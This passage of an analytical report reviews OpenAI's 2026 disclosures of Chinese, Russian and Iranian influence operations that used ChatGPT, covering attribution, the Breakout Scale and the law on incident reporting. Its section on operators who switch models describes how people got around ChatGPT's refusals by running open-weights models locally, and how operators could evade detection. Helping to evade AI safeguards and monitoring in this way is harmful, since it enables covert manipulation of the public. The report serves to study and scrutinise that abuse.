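Chinese police very probably both sponsored and ran the campaign against Takaichi (high confidence). This fits Meta's 2023 conclusion that people associated with Chinese law enforcement ran Spamouflage. OpenAI did not name the user, the province or the police force, and did not explain how it connected the account to law enforcement.

Three other operations in the February report look more like contract work. A user in Pakistan, connected to a for-hire business, generated comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The user's instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates, but OpenAI did not say who gave them. Another user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics and pasted in feedback from a manager. Many of the articles appeared under the name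 of Manuel Godsin, a Norwegian-trained scholar who does not seem to exist.

The last of the three operations involved Rybar, a Russian propaganda brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so there may have been no client.

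### Chinese accounts and American data centres

The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts that "likely originated in China". One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The people running it asked OpenAI's models for comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions and linked to real news stories about the auctions. They also generated comments about Chinese dissidents, but the models refused to write personal attacks on one dissident.

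OpenAI thought the operators were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. This attribution is unusually specific because it describes both the operator and a type of sponsor. But OpenAI did not name the company or any province, and it did not say which evidence pointed to the clients. That evidence most likely came from work reports the operators had uploaded. Even if the company had such clients, they may not have ordered the data centre comments, since a contractor could have added a topic it thought would please them.

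The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments about American trade policy and asked for images that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for hired or organised commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the accounts belonged to.

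OpenAI also connected these accounts to others on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, though its models had not generated those posts. The accounts making the false claim repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The quoting accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X later suspended them. This evidence makes a connection likely, though one seller of fake accounts with two customers could produce the same pattern.

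OpenAI's explanation of the motive is weaker. It noted that the posts appeared soon after China's leaders made AI a priority, and compared them with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare earth companies. China might therefore want to damage OpenAI, but so might competitors and disgruntled users.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) described accounts that "very likely originated in Russia" and promoted the International Burke Institute. Meta's report that month covered the institute's advertising and its small following. OpenAI's report also describes how the operators made the institute look respectable.

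The institute's website gave an address in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to such experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. A paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised the website's articles, but not the articles themselves. One of the operators also wanted Russian-language summaries of posts from a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Western countries and Türkiye.

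Outsiders could check much of this. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt wrote that the site listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute published an unsigned statement disputing Le Monde's coverage but did not answer UNICEF's denial. After OpenAI shared information, Meta also acted against related accounts and found that the operators had tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on academic websites.

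The experts' denials prove that the institute was deceptive, but the public evidence that Russians ran it is mostly linguistic. An article on the site called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian and general Slavic word for a traffic light, which an English or German speaker would hardly use. Together with the prompts in Russian and the operators' requests to hide signs of Russian, this makes Russian operators very likely. OpenAI named no Russian company or agency. Real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

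### The false fronts of October

On 8 October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unidentified superior. Through an invented woman called Mia Clark, they controlled a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

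These employees did real research in good faith. They could have described their work and perhaps their pay to a reporter, but would have named Mia Clark as their employer. This makes a front that hires honest people harder to expose through its staff than a firm like the agency that approached Taylor Lorenz.

OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a particular group, although it saw signs of a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, which earlier reporting had described as a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The evidence indicates with high confidence that the operators were in Russia, but the superior who read the reports is still unknown.

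The operators wrote that in May they had posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Peru, telling them to hold events mentioning Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one of the events took place. A Polish report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entry.

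Outsiders confirmed the event and the reaction. It is harder to confirm that the Russians caused the event, and OpenAI warned that the operators had claimed credit for other things they had nothing to do with. A school that still had the email could settle the question.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, pitched their work to editors and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Mina (2026) notes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins". Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles under four of the names and later removed the author pages. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, told NPR that the persona had posted in its community section, where staff do not review posts before publication.

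OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, but it could not identify the firm and named no client. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one byline, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. This may be a lead, though the name is common. If OpenAI and Meta compared the persona's accounts and found a match, they might learn more about the operator than either could alone.

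### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 while working at Graphika. The table uses short names for OpenAI's 2026 cases.

| Category | What it takes | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs |
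| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | The Iranian operation's comments |
| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end); Rybar (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Rudnev and Africa (both low end); the Iranian operation's articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | The Russian operation in Latin America |
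| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

If ten fake accounts post a false story on X and only they repeat it, the story is in Category One. It reaches Category Three if unconnected groups on Facebook and Telegram pick it up, and Category Four if a newspaper reports it. The story is in Category Six if a government changes a rule because of it.

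According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Latin American case was the first OpenAI had rated Category Five. The rating was due to the reaction in Poland and would probably have been lower without that one politician.

The scale rates a campaign by the furthest point its message reached, whether or not anyone believed it, so a small campaign can rank above a large one. Rybar's material appeared on accounts with tens of thousands of followers, and one post had over 150,000 views, but the campaign stayed in Category Three because no mainstream outlet carried the material. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but it reached Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles.

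Ratings can also depend on operators' boasts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisited an earlier Category Three rating after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and others found that the partnerships it was based on were probably fictional. The Peruvian claim carries a similar risk, although press reports partly support it.

OpenAI did not rate the Chinese police operation. The scale would not have suited it well, because a message meant to frighten one dissident can succeed without anyone else seeing it. In the June report, the Category One rating appears in the discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", but SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* also applied it to the data centre campaign.

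### Trusting logs that outsiders cannot see

Readers cannot inspect the conversations on which OpenAI bases its findings, but OpenAI does publish some details that anyone can check, such as the Takaichi hashtag and the copied articles. Some of its findings also prompted outsiders, including Brandt's colleagues, to do their own checking.

This answer works much better for what the accounts did than for who sponsored them. Anyone can compare an article with the original, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the evidence that a Chinese technology company had provincial government clients. Meta's action against the Burke Institute adds some support, but Meta began with information from OpenAI, so the two findings are not fully independent.

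OpenAI could let an outside research group read the relevant files under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the files support the attribution, without exposing customers' conversations to the public. Meta has sometimes let Graphika study accounts before taking them down. OpenAI's reviewer would have to be a group that OpenAI does not fund, and it would still see only the files OpenAI chose.

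### Reporting on its own industry

OpenAI needs data centres, and in June it reported that Chinese accounts were campaigning against data centres. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a network whose nonprofit arm offered influencers money to warn about Chinese technology. OpenAI therefore has a reason to present opposition to its plans as foreign.

Critics can find reasons in the report for both suspicion and confidence. OpenAI devoted 14 pages to two campaigns that had achieved almost nothing, and presented them as attacks on American technological leadership. But it acknowledged that people were already concerned about energy prices, and said it had found no evidence that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts. At an OpenAI event, Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang stressed that they investigate deception and hidden coordination, not legitimate debate.

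SlashGear claimed in a headline that fake accounts "make Americans hate data centers", which OpenAI had not found. The article cited a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a nearby data centre than a nearby nuclear power plant. A network of accounts that few people read could not have produced that opinion. OpenAI's description of the accounts is probably accurate (moderate to high confidence), but opponents of data centres can reasonably object to how much attention it gave the accounts.

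The bigger problem is that OpenAI chooses which operations to publish, and readers do not know what it leaves out. If it listed every network it banned, with each one's subject and rating, readers could see whether campaigns about data centres were common or whether OpenAI reported them because it was convenient.

### Operators who switch models

A ban has little effect if the operator can run an open-weights model instead. The Chinese police user claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The Republican reply bots of 2024 also moved from OpenAI's models to an open one.

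Still, operators keep coming back to ChatGPT. The June groups used it from China through VPNs even though they had good Chinese models available, and OpenAI could not say why. Some of the most revealing material in 2026 was office paperwork. Darren Linvill told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, and that "it helped get them caught". If they had used ChatGPT only to write propaganda, a ban on generating it would not have exposed them, since a careful operator can do that elsewhere.

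This source of evidence may not last, because operators can learn from each published case to keep status reports, clients' names and managers' instructions out of American chatbots. OpenAI could still learn about operators from other companies, as it did when Meta supplied the lead on the African articles. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) also started with a tip from WhatsApp.

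### Few domestic cases

None of the nine operations in these reports came from the United States. Four came from Russia, three from China and one from Iran, while the Rudnev campaign involved people in several countries. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations since it began reporting. The best-known of these that served domestic politics, such as Comm&Sense's in the Philippines, were also outside the United States.

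There are legitimate reasons why OpenAI finds more foreign cases than domestic ones. It does not allow access from Russia, China or Iran, so anyone using its products there is breaking its rules. Someone who writes prompts in Russian through a VPN is also easy to spot, while an American consultant who orders 200 English posts about a Senate race looks like any other campaign customer. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that much suspicious activity falls into a grey zone, where the same request could be innocent or abusive.

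Publishing is also riskier for OpenAI when the accused operator is American. An American firm wrongly accused of running fake accounts for a party might sue for defamation and complain to Congress, which Russian operators are unlikely to do. OpenAI also declined to comment on the Republican reply bots. The lack of American cases is therefore weak evidence that American operators do not use ChatGPT for covert campaigns. OpenAI could address the criticism without naming anyone by publishing how many domestic networks it banned.

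### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. The usual deadline is 15 days. The term covers four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a model that evades control
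- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A person who asks a chatbot for 500 fake comments does none of these, even if the comments swing an election. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours but covers the same kinds of harm. Covert influence is almost certainly not reportable under either law.

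The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights.

That last item could cover some influence operations. If a hidden sponsor used voters' religious beliefs to target them with AI-written messages in a European Parliament election, the sponsor would probably have broken data protection law, and a regulator could argue that the model had indirectly led to the breach. That argument would be much harder to make about the Burke Institute's posts, because publishing a misleading index breaks no obvious rule of that kind.

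The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats harmful manipulation of large populations as a systemic risk. Developers that sign it must assess whether a model could be used that way, but not every network of fake accounts counts as a reportable incident. No EU rule clearly requires OpenAI to publish a case or name its sponsor.

### Who receives the evidence now

OpenAI mostly shares evidence with other companies, which can act on it immediately. It sent Meta information about the Burke Institute, and Meta removed related accounts. In October it said it had also shared information on both operations with "the relevant authorities", which could mean intelligence agencies, police or regulators, in one country or several.

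In the United States, it is no longer obvious who those authorities would be. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo that narrowed criminal enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had been a main contact for technology companies. Later that year, the government moved to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that Brandt once directed.

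The October report came out less than four weeks before the US midterm elections, and some of the Iranian material was about American politics. Election officials could learn from it that fake journalists existed, but not whether any federal agency was following the case. OpenAI's evidence could have reached investigators abroad more easily, for example in Peru, where the education authority was itself a victim of the impersonation.

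### What a fuller report could contain

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies learned to do, so that journalists, researchers and other companies have a continuous record to work from. This would help, but Twitter's example shows that a voluntary practice can end when a company changes hands. The content of the reports also matters, as the table illustrates with OpenAI's data centre case.

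| Item | What OpenAI published | What it could add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link reached | An unnamed private company, "likely" | Separate confidence levels for the company and for its clients | Very little |
| Clients | Provincial governments | The provinces, if the documents name them | Could repeat a contractor's boast |
| Payment trail | Nothing | Whether the subscription payments led to the company, a reseller or a borrowed card | Teaches operators which payments to avoid |
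| Hand-off | Nothing | Which platforms and authorities received the evidence, and when | Could alert people under investigation |

OpenAI could state in every case, with almost no extra effort, which link in the chain from the posts to the sponsor it reached. "Chinese-origin" may describe a police officer, a contractor or a student, and readers should not have to guess which. Stating the type of evidence would also help, such as whether a client's name came from a contract or a sales pitch.

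Client names that appear in chats are the most useful details and the most dangerous to publish. Rybar's proposals and the Peruvian claim show that operators oversell themselves. A consultant could name a senator in a pitch without having met the senator, and publishing the name a week before an election could harm the senator more than the consultant's fake accounts. A sensible rule would be for OpenAI to publish a client's name only when something besides the operator's words supports it, such as a payment, a signed contract or messages from the client. OpenAI could still pass uncorroborated names to investigators.

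Even that requires care with lawful speech. A law requiring AI companies to report every suspected hidden client would force them to search political conversations much more widely. With the weak filter in the earlier example, about five of every six customers reported would have done nothing wrong, and some of those would be activists with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Payment details could take an investigator one step closer to the sponsor, but they normally lead to the operator, so publishing them would help only slightly. It would be more useful for OpenAI to preserve them and give them to someone who can demand the operator's bank records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages can voluntarily give their contents to the government. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots, but account and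 payment records generally have less protection than conversations.

Election authorities often need the evidence before the public does. A company that finds a covert campaign three weeks before a vote could tell the responsible election authority at once. After the investigation or the vote, it could publish which authority it told and when. Readers would then know that somebody with legal powers had the evidence, and reporters could ask what had happened to it.

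The company would sometimes find it hard to choose which authority to send logs to. Malaysia's regulator was investigating a platform whose operator had sought the regulator's business, and an authority in another country might be more interested in identifying a government's critics than in protecting voters. Sending such an authority the logs of a network that posted against the government could expose dissidents to arrest. The company would therefore need to be able to refuse and to say publicly that it had.
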